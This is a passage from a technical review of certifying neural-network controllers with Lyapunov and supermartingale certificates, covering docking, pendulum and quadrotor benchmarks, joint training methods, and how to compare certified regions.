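The remaining, weaker result is that a trajectory reaches T and returns after every exit, as long as it stays in the domain. The problem is the shape of the sets, since a pendulum has to gain speed before its lean can shrink, and it is not evidence against the policies. A set with a more suitable shape might well be closed, and a verifier could test this by bounding the next state for every state in T and every disturbance.

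### Reaching the target with a given probability

*Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2022) replaced certainty with a chosen probability p. The system must have a probability of at least p of reaching T without first entering an unsafe set. Its behavior after reaching T doesn't matter, so T need not be closed.

Their certificate, the reach-avoid supermartingale, is again continuous and never negative. It must also satisfy three conditions:

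- V(x) ≤ 1 at every starting state.
- V(x) ≥ 1/(1 − p) at every unsafe state.
- V falls by at least ε on average at every state outside T where V(x) ≤ 1/(1 − p).

The proof uses a classical inequality. If a non-negative quantity never rises on average, the chance that it ever reaches a level λ is at most its starting value divided by λ. For p = 0.95, V starts at 1 or less and must reach 20 before the system can enter an unsafe state, so the chance of entering one is at most 5 per cent. If V stays below 20, it keeps falling on average until the system reaches T.

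An engineer can also treat the boundary of the domain as unsafe. The proof then covers trajectories that might leave the domain, but the probability it guarantees is below 1.

A higher required probability makes the check harder. Going from p = 0.95 to p = 0.99 raises the required level from 20 to 100, so V must rise by at least 99 instead of 19 over the same distance. With the grid margin described above, the spacing would have to be roughly five times finer, which requires about 27 times as many points for two state variables.

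The theorem holds for any fixed policy. Žikelić and colleagues say the method can be used to verify a fixed policy, fine-tune a trained policy that fails, or learn a policy from scratch. Their experiments on three tasks, which they summarise as showing that the method learns policies efficiently, are evidence about joint training. *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (2023) uses a similar supermartingale argument, also for policies that are still being learned.

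### Docking a spacecraft

The docking task has no random disturbances. Its four state variables describe the position and velocity of a 12-kilogram spacecraft moving in a plane. The spacecraft must use its thrusters to come within half a metre of a second spacecraft at the origin. Its speed must never exceed 0.2 metres per second plus a small allowance that grows with distance from the origin. At ten metres, the limit is about 0.22 metres per second.

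In *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024) first trained networks of several sizes with standard PPO. They simulated each network from rest at 4,000 random positions up to ten metres away along each axis.

| Neurons per hidden layer | Runs within the speed limit | Runs that docked | Average steps to dock |
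|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 4 | 100% | 10% | 1,821 |
| 8, 8 | 11% | 100% | 389 |
| 16, 16 | 30% | 100% | 50 |
| 32, 32 | 5% | 100% | 59 |
| 64, 64 | 100% | 100% | 55 |
| 64, 64, 64, 64 | 100% | 99% | 58 |
| 200, 200 | 92% | 100% | 51 |

All but the smallest network docked almost every time. Compliance with the speed limit ranged from 5 to 100 per cent and did not rise steadily with network size. Mandal and colleagues conclude that docking is easy to learn but that safety is not robust. The network with two layers of 64 neurons docked and obeyed the speed limit in every run, which would make it a natural candidate for post-hoc certification. For the proofs, however, Mandal and colleagues chose a smaller controller with two layers of 20 neurons to keep verification fast.

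Their certificate resembles that of Žikelić and colleagues, but without the randomness. V is at most 1 at every starting state and slightly above 1 at every unsafe state. It falls by at least ε = 10⁻⁷ at each step that starts outside the goal with V ≤ 1. A trajectory can therefore never reach an unsafe state, and it must eventually reach the goal. Positions more than a metre outside the square of starting positions count as unsafe, so the proof also shows that the spacecraft stays in the checked area. The bound on the time to reach the goal is weak, however, because at that rate V could take ten million steps to fall by 1.

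The program starts with a controller trained by reinforcement learning and changes it during the search, using the joint-training loop described in the first section. Marabou, a verifier for neural networks, searches for counterexamples, and the program adds states near each one to the training data.

Mandal and colleagues ran this loop five times for each starting square, with a limit of 12 hours. A plain certificate succeeded only once, for the smallest square, which reaches one metre from the origin along each axis. They then fixed V by hand in the goal and in the unsafe set, so the network had to learn it only for the states in between. This method succeeded in all five runs for a square reaching two metres, in two of five for three metres, and in none for four or five metres.

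To go further, they divided the task into stages. Each new controller only has to bring the spacecraft into the region covered by the previous certificate, where the previous controller takes over. With five controllers in sequence, they certified a square reaching 11 metres from the origin, and all five runs of the last stage succeeded. Total times ranged from 5.7 to 9.1 hours, counting only the fastest run of each earlier stage, including the three-metre stage, where most runs had failed.

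In the original benchmark, the spacecraft starts up to 150 metres away, and the certified square covers about 0.7 per cent of the starting area. The success rates are also for joint training, so they are not evidence about the PPO policies in the table.

### An attempt on the original docking controller

A companion paper, *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers* by Mandal, Newell and colleagues (2024), reports an attempt to certify a controller trained without verification in mind. It uses k-induction, which proves a statement about whole trajectories by checking k consecutive steps from an arbitrary state. The verifier has to handle k copies of the controller, one for each step.

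The distance to the goal would be the obvious quantity to check, but it doesn't always fall, because a spacecraft that is drifting away first has to brake. Mandal and colleagues therefore checked that, after k steps,

either |x| + |y| or |v_x| + |v_y| is lower by at least ε,

where x and y give the position, and v_x and v_y the velocity. If this holds at every state along a trajectory, the spacecraft must at some point move towards the goal. Otherwise its speed would have to keep falling by ε until it was negative.

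The first controller tested came from the original benchmark and has two hidden layers of 256 neurons. Verification was slow, and in many regions the verifier found counterexamples for every k tested. In one of them, the spacecraft starts 0.74 metres from the origin, moves steadily away, and turns back only after many steps. Such a path violates the condition but may still end in docking, so the counterexamples do not show that the controller fails to dock.

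Mandal and colleagues then changed the training to use a smaller network, starting positions closer to the goal, and a reward based on |x| + |y|. The new controller flew almost straight to the goal from the same starting state. They proved the condition for positions up to 25 metres from the origin along each axis and velocities up to 0.2 metres per second along each axis. To do so, they divided this box into 71 regions, which each needed between 1 and 12 steps. Half the regions took less than two seconds, while the slowest took 72 minutes. The regions near the goal were the hardest.

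This proof is useful for stability because it rules out resting points in the box away from the goal. If the spacecraft came to rest at such a point, neither quantity would ever fall from there. The goal itself must be an exception, since neither quantity can fall below zero.

But the proof does not show that the spacecraft will dock. Mandal and colleagues point out that they would also have to show that a spacecraft moving towards the goal keeps getting closer, and they leave this to future work. The argument also requires the condition to hold at every state a trajectory visits, but the check covers only the states in the box, and a spacecraft that exceeds 0.2 metres per second along one axis is outside it.

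### Why reachability analysis gave no guarantee

Mandal and colleagues also tried to follow whole sets of states through time. The forward method computes a set that contains every state reachable from the starting set, then repeats the calculation until the result fits inside the goal. They could not find such a sequence of sets. They also tried working backwards from the goal, but had difficulty finding large enough sets of earlier states.

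A third attempt divided the state space into cells and drew an arrow from one cell to another whenever some state in the first could reach the second in one step. If such a graph has no cycles and no path that leaves the checked area, every trajectory must end in the goal. The resulting graph had cycles, even with smaller cells, and every cell had a path out of the area.

These paths need not correspond to real trajectories, because the arrows don't record where in a cell the state was. In the clipped example without disturbances, the states between 0.3 and 0.4 move to between 0.26 and 0.38. The cell from 0.3 to 0.4 therefore has an arrow to itself, although every state in it leaves within four steps. In the docking graph, one path approaches the goal for three cells, then reverses its velocity and drifts away. Mandal and colleagues consider this path spurious, which suggests that the failure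 is due more to the cells than to the controller.

### A value function that does fall

The previous section showed that discounting can make a value function rise along a good trajectory. *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Contro and colleagues, 2026) proves that discounting becomes an advantage with a different choice of reward. The theorem covers a broad class of requirements, all of the form "if A happens infinitely often, so does B". The relevant requirement here is that the policy keeps returning to a target set T.

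Give a reward of 1 at every step that starts in T and 0 otherwise, and let R(x) be the expected discounted sum of these rewards from state x. Outside T, the present step earns nothing, so R(x) = γ E[R(x_next)]. On average, then, R grows by a factor of 1/γ at each step until the system reaches T. The certificate is

W(x) = 1/(1 − γ) − R(x).

W is never negative, because R cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ), and it falls wherever R rises. If the policy reaches T within H steps on average from every state, W falls by at least (1 − γ)γ^(H−1) per step. W then meets the requirements for a ranking supermartingale, apart from continuity.

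The theorem assumes that a policy reaches T with probability 1 and concludes that W is a certificate. It can't show that a given policy succeeds, but it does identify a function worth testing. This helps with certification after training because one can estimate R for a frozen policy, whatever reward it was trained on, though a verifier still has to check the result.

*Quantitative Supermartingale Certificates* (2025) gives related results on when certificates exist. Its proof rules are complete for finite systems and, up to an arbitrarily small approximation, for general state spaces.

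Abate and colleagues tested their theorem on a small grid world with random moves. They calculated the value functions exactly, checked the certificate conditions, and confirmed the probabilities with PRISM, a separate verification program. The theorem also holds for continuous states, but there a neural network would have to approximate R, and small errors could hide the decrease in W. Suppose γ = 0.99 and the system stays in T once it arrives. From a state 100 steps away, W falls by 0.37 in the next step, so an error of less than 0.18 in R is harmless. From 1,000 steps away, W falls by only 0.00004, while R can be as large as 100 elsewhere.

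## What did authors change in training to obtain verifiable controllers?

From 2021 on, most groups that wanted a proof for a neural controller trained it together with its certificate. They kept the networks small, forced the controller to output the correct action at the goal, and trained on counterexamples. Later methods required the certificate to decrease at fewer states and trained the networks to be easier to verify. These methods produced proofs for pendulums, path-following vehicles, cartpoles and quadrotors.

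The evidence that joint training was necessary is much weaker. The papers justify it by noting that reinforcement-learned policies come without guarantees, but the experiments mostly compare the new controllers with LQR or with earlier joint-training methods. One group started from a reinforcement-learned policy but changed it before running the verifier. Some of the improvements also apply only to the certificate, so they would help with a fixed controller too.

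### The correct action at the goal

In *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control*, Dai and colleagues removed the offset problem by construction. Their controller is

π(x) = clip(φ(x) − φ(x*) + u*),

where φ is the network, x* is the goal and u* is the input that holds the system there. At the goal the two network terms cancel, so the output is u* whatever the network's parameters are. In the earlier example with an offset, the network computed −0.7x + 0.01. Subtracting its value at 0 leaves −0.7x, and the goal is an equilibrium again.

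An engineer could make the same correction to a trained policy without retraining it. The subtraction shifts the action at every state, so the result would be a different controller and would need to be tested again.

The certificate has a similar form:

V(x) = φ_V(x) − φ_V(x*) + |R(x − x*)|₁.

The last term, a sum of absolute values, is needed because both networks use leaky ReLU units. The graph of such a network consists of flat pieces, and the goal usually lies inside one of them. On that piece, the difference φ_V(x) − φ_V(x*) is a tilted plane, which is negative on one side of the goal. The sum of absolute values forms a funnel with its tip at the goal, which outweighs the tilt if the matrix R is large enough.

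### A mixed-integer test inside the training loop

Dai and colleagues check the conditions on a box around the goal by solving two mixed-integer programs. One finds the state where V falls furthest short of a required positive value. The other finds the state where V(x_next) − (1 − ε₂)V(x) is largest, with ε₂ a small positive rate. If both maxima are zero, the conditions hold on the whole box, but training stops when the maxima are around 10⁻⁶, so tiny violations may remain.

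The programs require everything in the loop to be piecewise linear, including the physics, so the group first trained another network to approximate the equations of motion. The proof holds for this approximation. They tested the controllers on the real equations only by simulation. For a quadrotor in three dimensions, V sometimes rose along the simulated trajectories, although the quadrotor always reached its hovering position. A more accurate approximation would have needed a network too large for the solver.

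The networks are small because each neuron can add a binary variable to the program. The pendulum controller has two layers of 2 neurons. For the three-dimensional quadrotor, the controller has layers of 16 and 8 neurons, the certificate network has layers of 16, 12 and 8, and the network that imitates the physics has layers of 10 and 10. The program includes the certificate network twice, once for each of two consecutive states, so the networks contribute up to 116 binary variables. The original docking controller in the previous section alone has 512 neurons.

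When the solver finds a violation, the training program can either add the counterexamples to its training data or reduce the worst violation directly. To reduce it directly, the program records which neurons are on and off at the state where the violation is largest. With this pattern fixed, the size of the violation is an explicit function of the networks' parameters, so gradient descent can lower it.

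| System | State variables | Adding counterexamples | Reducing the worst violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 8.4 seconds | 224 seconds |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | 948 seconds | 1,005 seconds |
| Quadrotor in three dimensions | 12 | No result after 5 days | 65.7 hours |

These are average times for fairly small boxes. Larger boxes took up to three hours for the pendulum and a day for the planar quadrotor. The averages exclude two planar quadrotor runs in which the counterexample method timed out. Dai and colleagues suspect that this method overfits when a few counterexamples have to represent a space with twelve variables, but they call the comparison inconclusive.

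The larger pendulum box covers a full turn and speeds of up to 5. The certified region is the largest sublevel set inside the box, and Dai and colleagues call this region small. All their simulated trajectories reached the goal, including those that started outside the box. Joint training therefore does not guarantee a certificate that covers most of the region of attraction.

### Ten thousand flights against LQR

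Dai and colleagues also simulated the planar quadrotor with both the trained network and an LQR controller, starting from 10,000 random states in a box with about twice the volume of the one they had verified.

| | Network reaches the goal | Network fails |
|---|---|---|
| LQR reaches the goal | 8,078 | 0 |
| LQR fails | 1,918 | 4 |

The network succeeded in all but four cases, and LQR never succeeded where the network failed. These results are the basis for the claim that the network "outperforms a baseline LQR controller". LQR did worse partly because its calculation ignores the limits on thrust. When Dai and colleagues raised these limits, LQR could stabilise the quadrotor from many of the states where it had failed.

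A policy trained by PPO with the same thrust limits would have been a more informative comparison. It would also have learned to respect the limits, and it might have flown as well in these tests. Trying to find a certificate for that policy could then have tested whether joint training was needed. Dai and colleagues write that reinforcement-learned controllers "generally lack theoretical guarantees", but this describes the field in 2021, not the result of trying to certify one.

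### Faster counterexamples and the real equations

In *Neural Lyapunov Control for Discrete-Time Systems*, Wu, Kantaros and colleagues (2023) removed the need for a network that imitates the physics. They divide the state space into boxes and, on each box, bound the equations of motion above and below by linear functions, which a mixed-integer program can handle. If the solver returns a state that violates the conditions only because the bounds are loose, they split that box and try again.

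They also relaxed the requirement at the goal. Their proof excludes a small cube around it but, unlike many such proofs, also establishes what happens there. A trajectory reaches the cube in finite time. It may leave again, but from then on it stays in a slightly larger set around the goal and keeps returning to the cube. The controller's output at the goal may be slightly wrong, as long as the error is small compared with the cube. The earlier controller that settles at 0.02 would meet this requirement with an excluded interval of |x| < 0.05, because the function |x| falls by at least 0.015 per step between 0.05 and 0.4, and states in the interval stay there.

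Most of the speed comes from a fast search for counterexamples. The program starts from random states and uses gradients to move each one in the direction that makes the violation worse, while keeping it inside the box. The exact solver runs only after a block of training steps. With this search, the method succeeded in every run on all four benchmarks. When Wu and colleagues replaced it with the exact solver, the average pendulum run went from 8 seconds to more than 300, and the success rate fell to 80 per cent. On path tracking, the success rate fell to 10 per cent and the average region shrank to 1.1.

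| Benchmark | Initial controller | Size of certified region | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | LQR | 61 ± 31 | 8.1 seconds |
| Path tracking | LQR | 8 ± 3 | 9.8 seconds |
| Path tracking | PPO | 9 ± 3.5 | 14 seconds, plus 155 for PPO |
| Cartpole | LQR | 0.021 ± 0.012 | Up to 1.6 hours |
| Planar quadrotor | LQR | 0.011 ± 0.008 | 13 hours |

Wu and colleagues call their method the first automated one to return a provably stable controller for the cartpole and the planar quadrotor. None of the methods they compared it with did so. But the regions in which stability is proved are very small. The cartpole's region has a volume of 0.021, the same as a four-dimensional cube that extends 0.19 from its centre along each axis. The proof excludes a cube that extends 0.1 from the goal, so it covers only distances from 0.1 to, on average, about twice that. The planar quadrotor's region is equivalent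 in volume to a cube that extends 0.24.

Wu and colleagues also compared their joint method with a fixed linear controller, LQR with a quadratic certificate. LQR had a region of 14 for the pendulum and 1.02 for path tracking, and no certificate for the other two systems. This is the closest the study comes to a fixed-controller comparison, but the joint method changed both the controller and the certificate, and Wu and colleagues used different verifiers for the two methods. A true fixed-controller comparison would also need a neural certificate for the LQR controller, checked by the same solver, which the study did not include.

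### A PPO policy as the starting point

The path-tracking run that began with PPO is the most relevant to post-hoc certification. Wu and colleagues proceeded in four steps:

1. Train a policy by PPO, with a reward that grows as the state gets closer to the goal.
2. Hold the policy fixed and train a certificate for it, using the cheap search for counterexamples.
3. Train the policy and the certificate together.
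4. Run the exact solver, and return to joint training with any counterexamples it finds.

After the second step, they had a fixed reinforcement-learned policy and a certificate fitted to it. Running the solver then would have shown whether the policy needed further change, but the main text reports no such test. The final proofs apply only to the policies produced by joint training.

Every run ended with a proof, after an average of 14 seconds, which suggests that PPO produced a good starting point. If the parameters hardly moved, the original policies may have been close to certifiable, but Wu and colleagues do not report the size of the change.

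They conclude from a measurement that the variant that started from PPO "slightly outperforms LQR initialization". But the average regions differ by only 1, while individual runs vary by 3 or more, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

### A decrease only where the proof needs it

Both of these methods check that V decreases throughout a box, then look for a sublevel set that fits inside it. In *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024) argue that this is needlessly strict, because the proof covers only the states inside the sublevel set. They use the condition from the first section, which requires V to decrease only at states where it is below ρ.

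For the earlier clipped controller, with V(x) = x² and the box |x| ≤ 0.6, the older test fails because x² increases over time when |x| > 0.5. The engineer would have to guess a smaller box, and training would keep adjusting the controller to fix states that no controller with this motor can stabilize. The new test succeeds with ρ just below 0.25 and certifies almost the whole region of attraction.

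The new condition also allows the edge of the box to cut through the sublevel set, as long as no trajectory jumps out. Yang and colleagues illustrate this with a system of two state variables that both shrink by 10 per cent per step, with V(x) = x₁² + x₂² and a box from −1 to 1 in each direction. The largest sublevel set inside the box is a circle with an area of 3.14. But no trajectory leaves the square, so the whole square, with an area of 4, belongs to the certified region. The gain increases with the number of variables. With six variables, the ball would fill only 8 per cent of the cube.

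The controller in this example never changes. The new condition improves the certificate and would enlarge the certified region of a fixed policy in the same way.

Yang and colleagues add that the older sublevel sets might not be safe, since a discrete-time state can jump across the edge of the box. They extend this criticism to the method of Wu and colleagues, which seems unfair because Wu and colleagues compute how far a single step can carry the state outside the box and choose a level below every value of V in that region.

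Yang and colleagues also changed the training. They subtract the controller's error at the goal, as in the formula above. During training they use only the gradient search, which takes little compute, and they run the exact verifier, alpha-beta-CROWN, at the end. They conclude that "cheap adversarial attacks with strategic regularization are sufficient" to guide training, and the proofs they obtained support this. Long and colleagues later extended this method to multi-step certificates.

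The most ambitious proofs by Yang and colleagues are for output feedback, where the controller measures only part of the state, such as the pendulum's angle. Another network, the observer, estimates the full state from these measurements, and all three networks are trained together. The proof has to cover both the true state and the error in the estimate, which doubles the number of variables to four for the pendulum and twelve for the planar quadrotor. The pendulum's motor is also much weaker than in Wu and colleagues' benchmark, producing at most a third of gravity's largest torque. Yang and colleagues describe these as the first formal proofs for neural controllers and observers with output feedback.

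### Training on the verifier's bounds

A verifier may reject a controller even though the Lyapunov function V decreases everywhere, because the verifier's bounds are too loose. Training on sampled states cannot fix this, since no sample violates the decrease condition. Certified training therefore minimises the verifier's upper bound on the violation over a whole box of states.

The one-variable example shows how this affects the controller. Ignore the motor's limit and consider the box from x = 0.1 to x = 0.15. A crude verifier bounds 1.2x and the control separately and adds the bounds. With u = −0.7x, its upper bound on the next state is 1.2 × 0.15 − 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.11. This is more than 0.1, the smallest state in the box, so the verifier cannot rule out that x² rises, even though the state actually halves. With u = −0.9x, the bound is 0.09, which is below 0.1, so the proof succeeds.

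Both controllers are stable, and the usual training has no counterexamples to use for either. Training on the bound would still move the gain from 0.7 towards 0.9, because that makes the controller easier to verify. If the controller is fixed, the verifier can split the box instead. On the box from 0.1 to 0.12, the bound for a gain of 0.7 is 0.074, which is small enough. The fixed controller can then pass too, but the verifier has to check more boxes.

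Wu and colleagues use a limited form of this idea. For some of their certificates, they add to the training loss the amount by which alpha-beta-CROWN's lower bound on V drops below zero. *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (2024) combines certified training with branch-and-bound, which repeatedly splits boxes, as the verifier does. It covers full-state and output feedback and trains the controller and V together.

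### The shape of the certificate

Several groups restricted the form of V so that less remained to prove. In *Lyapunov Neural Network with Region of Attraction Search*, Wang, Andersson and Tron (2024) built V from functions that increase along every straight line away from the goal, so V is positive by construction and has no local minimum besides the goal. They compared it with an ordinary ReLU certificate in the method of Dai and colleagues, using the same controller network and certificates with similar numbers of units. The times are in minutes.

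| System | Ordinary certificate | New certificate | New certificate with region search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 97.2 | 24.3 | 250.0 |
| Path tracking | 45.1 | 4.8 | 32.4 |
| System with three variables | 21.4 | 10.1 | 76.9 |
| Cartpole | 74.8 | 57.2 | 69.3 |

The new form cut training time by between 24 and 89 per cent, and least on the cartpole, the system with the most state variables. The last column includes a search that enlarges a square or cube inside the sublevel set and then repairs any violations. Wang and colleagues plot the larger regions but don't give their areas or volumes.

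Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, compared six forms of V on the pendulum and path-tracking benchmarks of Wu and colleagues, with five runs for each form. The best neural form was the Polyak-Łojasiewicz network, or PLNet:

V(x) = ½ ‖G(x) − G(0)‖².

Here G is a network that stretches every distance by a factor between μ and ν. V therefore lies between μ²‖x‖²/2 and ν²‖x‖²/2, which keeps its sublevel sets from becoming long and thin. PLNet's average region was 132 on the pendulum, compared with 40 for an ordinary network, and 13.6 on path tracking, compared with 9.8. On the pendulum, every PLNet run passed the verifier on the first attempt, while the ordinary network needed more than five attempts on average.

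They also varied the upper factor ν on the pendulum, with μ fixed at 0.5. The region shrank from 262 at ν = 1 to 64 at ν = 16. This supports their view that rounder sublevel sets make better use of the box, although each value comes from a single run. The effect was weaker and less regular on path tracking.

In another of their six forms, they reversed post-hoc certification by choosing a quadratic V in advance and training only the controller. All five runs succeeded at the first attempt on both benchmarks, after about 11 seconds of training. The pendulum region was 60.45 in every run, because the box and the fixed V determine its size before training. This was larger than the average for the ordinary neural certificate. A simple certificate can therefore be enough when the controller can adapt to it.

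Ledesma Martin and Pauli then enlarged the regions without retraining the controller or the certificate, by checking the decrease condition on successive rings around the original box until verification failed. The average PLNet region on the pendulum grew from 132 to 821, and the quadratic certificate's region on path tracking grew from 12 to 56. These controllers were thus verified over a much larger region than the one in which they were trained to satisfy the conditions.

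The expansion is a successful post-hoc check, but joint training had already prepared the controllers it was applied to. The pendulum figures are less impressive than they look because the search allowed angles of up to 30 radians, almost five full turns in either direction, and counted each turn as a separate set of states.

### The dependence on a good start

Joint training can also fail, and several methods rely on LQR to prevent this. Ledesma Martin and Pauli write that training from random parameters "often fails to converge" because, they explain, a random controller may make the closed loop unstable, in which case training V yields nothing useful. They first train the controller to imitate LQR, then fit V with the controller fixed, and then train both together. Like Wu and colleagues, they do not report whether the verifier would have accepted the fixed controller before joint training.

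They make this claim from experience and give no failure rate for random starts. Dai and colleagues did start their pendulum networks from arbitrary parameters and succeeded within minutes, but on a box that reached only 36 degrees from upright. They then enlarged the box step by step, starting each time from the previous solution. A random start may therefore work if the first region is small enough, at least with two state variables. Wang and colleagues also enlarge their region gradually, but start both networks from the LQR solution.

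*PolarNet* (Zhong, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes how joint training can stall. V can develop a second minimum away from the goal. The slope of V is zero there, so V̇ is also zero, whatever the controller does. Training rewards the controller for moving downhill on V, so the controller steers nearby states into the false minimum. The Lyapunov risk is then zero and training changes nothing further, even though the system comes to rest in the wrong place.

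They give the example V(x) = x² + sin²(πx), which rises to about 1.28 at x = 0.56 and then dips to about 0.91 at x = 0.90. A controller that follows V downhill from x = 0.8 moves away from the goal and settles at 0.90. A verifier would reject this V, so getting stuck there prevents a proof of stability but does not produce a false one.

Training can stall in this way only if the controller adapts to the faulty certificate. If the controller is fixed and the closed loop does not rest at 0.90, trajectories pass through that point and V rises as they leave the dip. Samples there show a violation, so training can reshape V.

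PolarNet prevents false minima by setting V(x) = ‖Ψ(x)‖², where Ψ is an invertible network with Ψ(0) = 0. Zhong and colleagues tested it on one system with two state variables, which they designed to provoke false minima. An earlier joint-training method learned a V with several minima, and V decreased along its simulated trajectories without them reaching the goal. Replacing only the certificate network produced a controller that stabilised the system throughout the tested domain in simulation, but they did not formally verify this result. The test shows that trajectories can stall at false minima, but not how often they do so on standard benchmarks.

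Zhong and colleagues say that PolarNet has no clear advantage for certifying existing systems. They also call it the first certificate network to enforce a single critical point (a point where the slope is zero). But the form Wang and colleagues used two years earlier had already ruled out false minima, and the PLNet also has only one critical point.

### Keeping the linear controller

Pauli and Barreau (2026), in *Joint Learning of Control Lyapunov Functions and Controllers via Stable-by-Design Surrogates*, keep a linear LQR controller permanently in the design and add a learned correction to it. The correction acts where the LQR controller alone would not make the Lyapunov function V fall fast enough. Close to the goal, the correction shrinks with the square of the distance, so the LQR controller dominates. They prove that the closed loop is stable near the goal whatever the networks learn.

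Further from the goal, Pauli and Barreau need the real motion to stay close to an altered version in which V always falls. Training reduces the gap between the two. If the gap is small enough everywhere outside a neighbourhood of the goal, the whole system is stable. They did not formally verify that the gap was small enough, but when they checked sampled points on a grid, V failed to decrease only near the goal.

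They simulated two systems with two state variables, each from 24 starting states, half of them outside the training domain. On one system, LQR reached the goal from 8 of the 24 states and the learned controller from all 24. On the other, the Van der Pol oscillator, LQR reached it from 22 and the learned controller from all 24. The method sets no limit on the input, and with one setting the learned controller's peak input on the oscillator was 8,614, compared with 17 for LQR. Requiring a slower decrease far from the goal lowered the peak to 29.

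Pauli and Barreau also tried Sontag's formula, a standard rule for computing a controller from a known Lyapunov function. With a quadratic function derived by hand, the resulting controller reached the goal from every starting state on both systems, so these two examples did not need a learned certificate.

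## Can the reported regions be compared?

For a planar quadrotor, Wu and colleagues certified a region with a volume of 0.011, while Long and colleagues certified one with a volume of 103 using an ordinary one-step certificate. The second volume is about 9,400 times the first, but because the quadrotor has six state variables, the larger region is only about 4.6 times as wide in each direction. An engineer cannot tell from either volume how much of the quadrotor's working range the proof covers.

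Volumes also depend on the units. Long and colleagues' one-step pendulum region has an area of 42.87 with angles in radians, or about 141,000 in degrees. To judge whether a region is small or large, we need to know how hard the system is to control and from how far away the controller can bring it back.

### How strong is the motor?

For a pendulum, one number describes most of the difficulty. If the mass m sits at the end of a rod of length ℓ and friction is negligible, the lean θ from upright obeys

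θ̈ = (g/ℓ) sin θ + u/(mℓ²),

where g is the acceleration of gravity and u is the motor's torque. If we measure time in units of √(ℓ/g), this becomes θ̈ = sin θ + u/(mgℓ). The only remaining parameter is the largest torque of the motor divided by mgℓ, the largest torque of gravity. With a ratio above 1, the motor can lift the pendulum from any position. With a lower ratio r, it can hold leans only up to arcsin r.

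Long and colleagues used two very different pendulums. The pendulum in their formal proofs (0.15 kilograms, 0.5 metres) has the ratio of about 8 mentioned earlier. For the swing-up pendulum in their sampled tests, they give m = ℓ = 1, g = 10 and a torque limit of 2, which they describe as mgℓ/5.

That fraction does not match the simulator they name. The documentation of Gymnasium's *Pendulum* confirms the torque limit and the value of g, and states that the current version behaves like the original one. The original source code, reproduced in *OpenAI Pendulum-v0*, computes the acceleration as

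(3g/2ℓ) sin θ + 3u/(mℓ²).

This is the equation for a uniform rod, whose weight acts at its midpoint. Gravity contributes at most 15 to the acceleration and the motor at most 6, so the ratio is 0.4 rather than 0.2. Unless Long and colleagues changed the simulator, their motor can hold the pendulum at leans of up to 24 degrees, not 12. The motor still has to swing the pendulum back and forth to raise it, because pushing at full torque from the bottom to the top does only 63 per cent of the work needed to lift the rod.

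| Study | Motor's limit | Gravity's peak | Ratio | Largest lean the motor can hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lechner and colleagues | 8 (change in speed per step) | 0.75 (same unit) | 10.7 | Any |
| Long and colleagues, formal proofs | 6 N m | 0.74 N m | 8.2 | Any |
| Yin and colleagues | 0.7 N m | 0.74 N m | 0.95 | 72° |
| Long and colleagues, sampled tests | 2 N m | 5 N m | 0.4 | 24° |
| Yang and colleagues, output feedback | At most a third of gravity's peak | | 0.33 | 19° |
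| Richards and colleagues | Not reported | Not reported | Below 1 | Not reported |

Richards and colleagues give no mass, length or torque limit, but their pendulum cannot recover from large leans, which implies a ratio below 1.

The ratio changes how we should judge a region. Suppose a certificate covers a pendulum at rest up to a lean of 20 degrees. That is 85 per cent of the range the motor can hold for the swing-up pendulum with a ratio of 0.4, but only 11 per cent for the pendulum with a ratio of 8. Long and colleagues note that earlier proofs for pendulums with tight torque limits typically covered only small neighbourhoods of the upright position. Those neighbourhoods were small partly because of the motor's limits.

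The ratio leaves out friction and the length of a time step. In the formally verified pendulum, the motor can change the speed by 8 radians per second in one 0.05-second step, and the highest speed in the checked box is 12 radians per second. The controller can therefore nearly stop the pendulum within two steps from any speed in the box.

### Shares of the box

Dividing a certified volume by the volume of the box the verifier searched removes the units. Long and colleagues give the limits of each box, so this ratio can be calculated for all three of their systems.

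| System | State variables | Volume of the box | Certified, M = 1 | Share, M = 1 | Share, M = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 576 | 42.87 | 7% | 16% |
| Path tracking | 2 | 36 | 21.81 | 61% | 66% |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | 2,714 | 103.26 | 4% | 4% |

The quadrotor has the largest region by raw volume and path tracking has the smallest, but the order is reversed by share. The error from estimating the volumes with random points is below 1 per cent, so it does not affect the comparison.

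Certifying only a small share of the box is weaker evidence of a poor certificate in six dimensions than in two. The quadrotor's certificate is quadratic, so its sublevel sets are ellipsoids, which can fill at most 8 per cent of a six-dimensional box without extending outside it. The certified region fills 4 per cent, about half of that maximum.

The share also depends on the choice of box. The pendulum's box spans almost four full turns. If the certified region lies within a single turn, a box one turn wide would have raised the share from 7 to 28 per cent with the same controller and proof.

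### From the box to the region of attraction

The clipped one-variable controller from the first section shows how much a certified percentage depends on the chosen box. Its region of attraction is |x| < 0.5, and the coarse analysis certified |x| ≤ 1/7. The certified interval covers 71 per cent of the box |x| ≤ 0.2, 24 per cent of the box |x| ≤ 0.6 and 14 per cent of the box |x| ≤ 1. It covers 29 per cent of the region of attraction regardless of the box.

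A share of the box also mixes two effects:

certified / box = (region of attraction / box) × (certified / region of attraction).

The share of the box that a certified region fills depends on both the controller and the certificate. A certificate that covers everything a weak controller can stabilize may fill as little of the box as a poor certificate for an excellent controller. Only coverage, the fraction of the controller's region of attraction that is certified, shows how well the certification worked. Long and colleagues report no simulated region of attraction for their verified controllers, so coverage cannot be calculated from their shares of the box.

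Richards and colleagues estimated coverage by simulating from a grid of states. With more than a few state variables, random starting states require less computation. If 10,000 of them converge and half of these lie in the certified region, the coverage is 50 per cent, give or take one percentage point at 95 per cent confidence. This error does not depend on the number of state variables, but the amount of computation does. If the region of attraction fills 4 per cent of the box, collecting 10,000 converging states takes about 250,000 simulations.

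The simulation runs for a limited time, so states that take longer to converge count as failures. This underestimates the region of attraction and overestimates the coverage. A trajectory that enters the certified region can count as converged at once, unless the proof excludes a ball around the goal.

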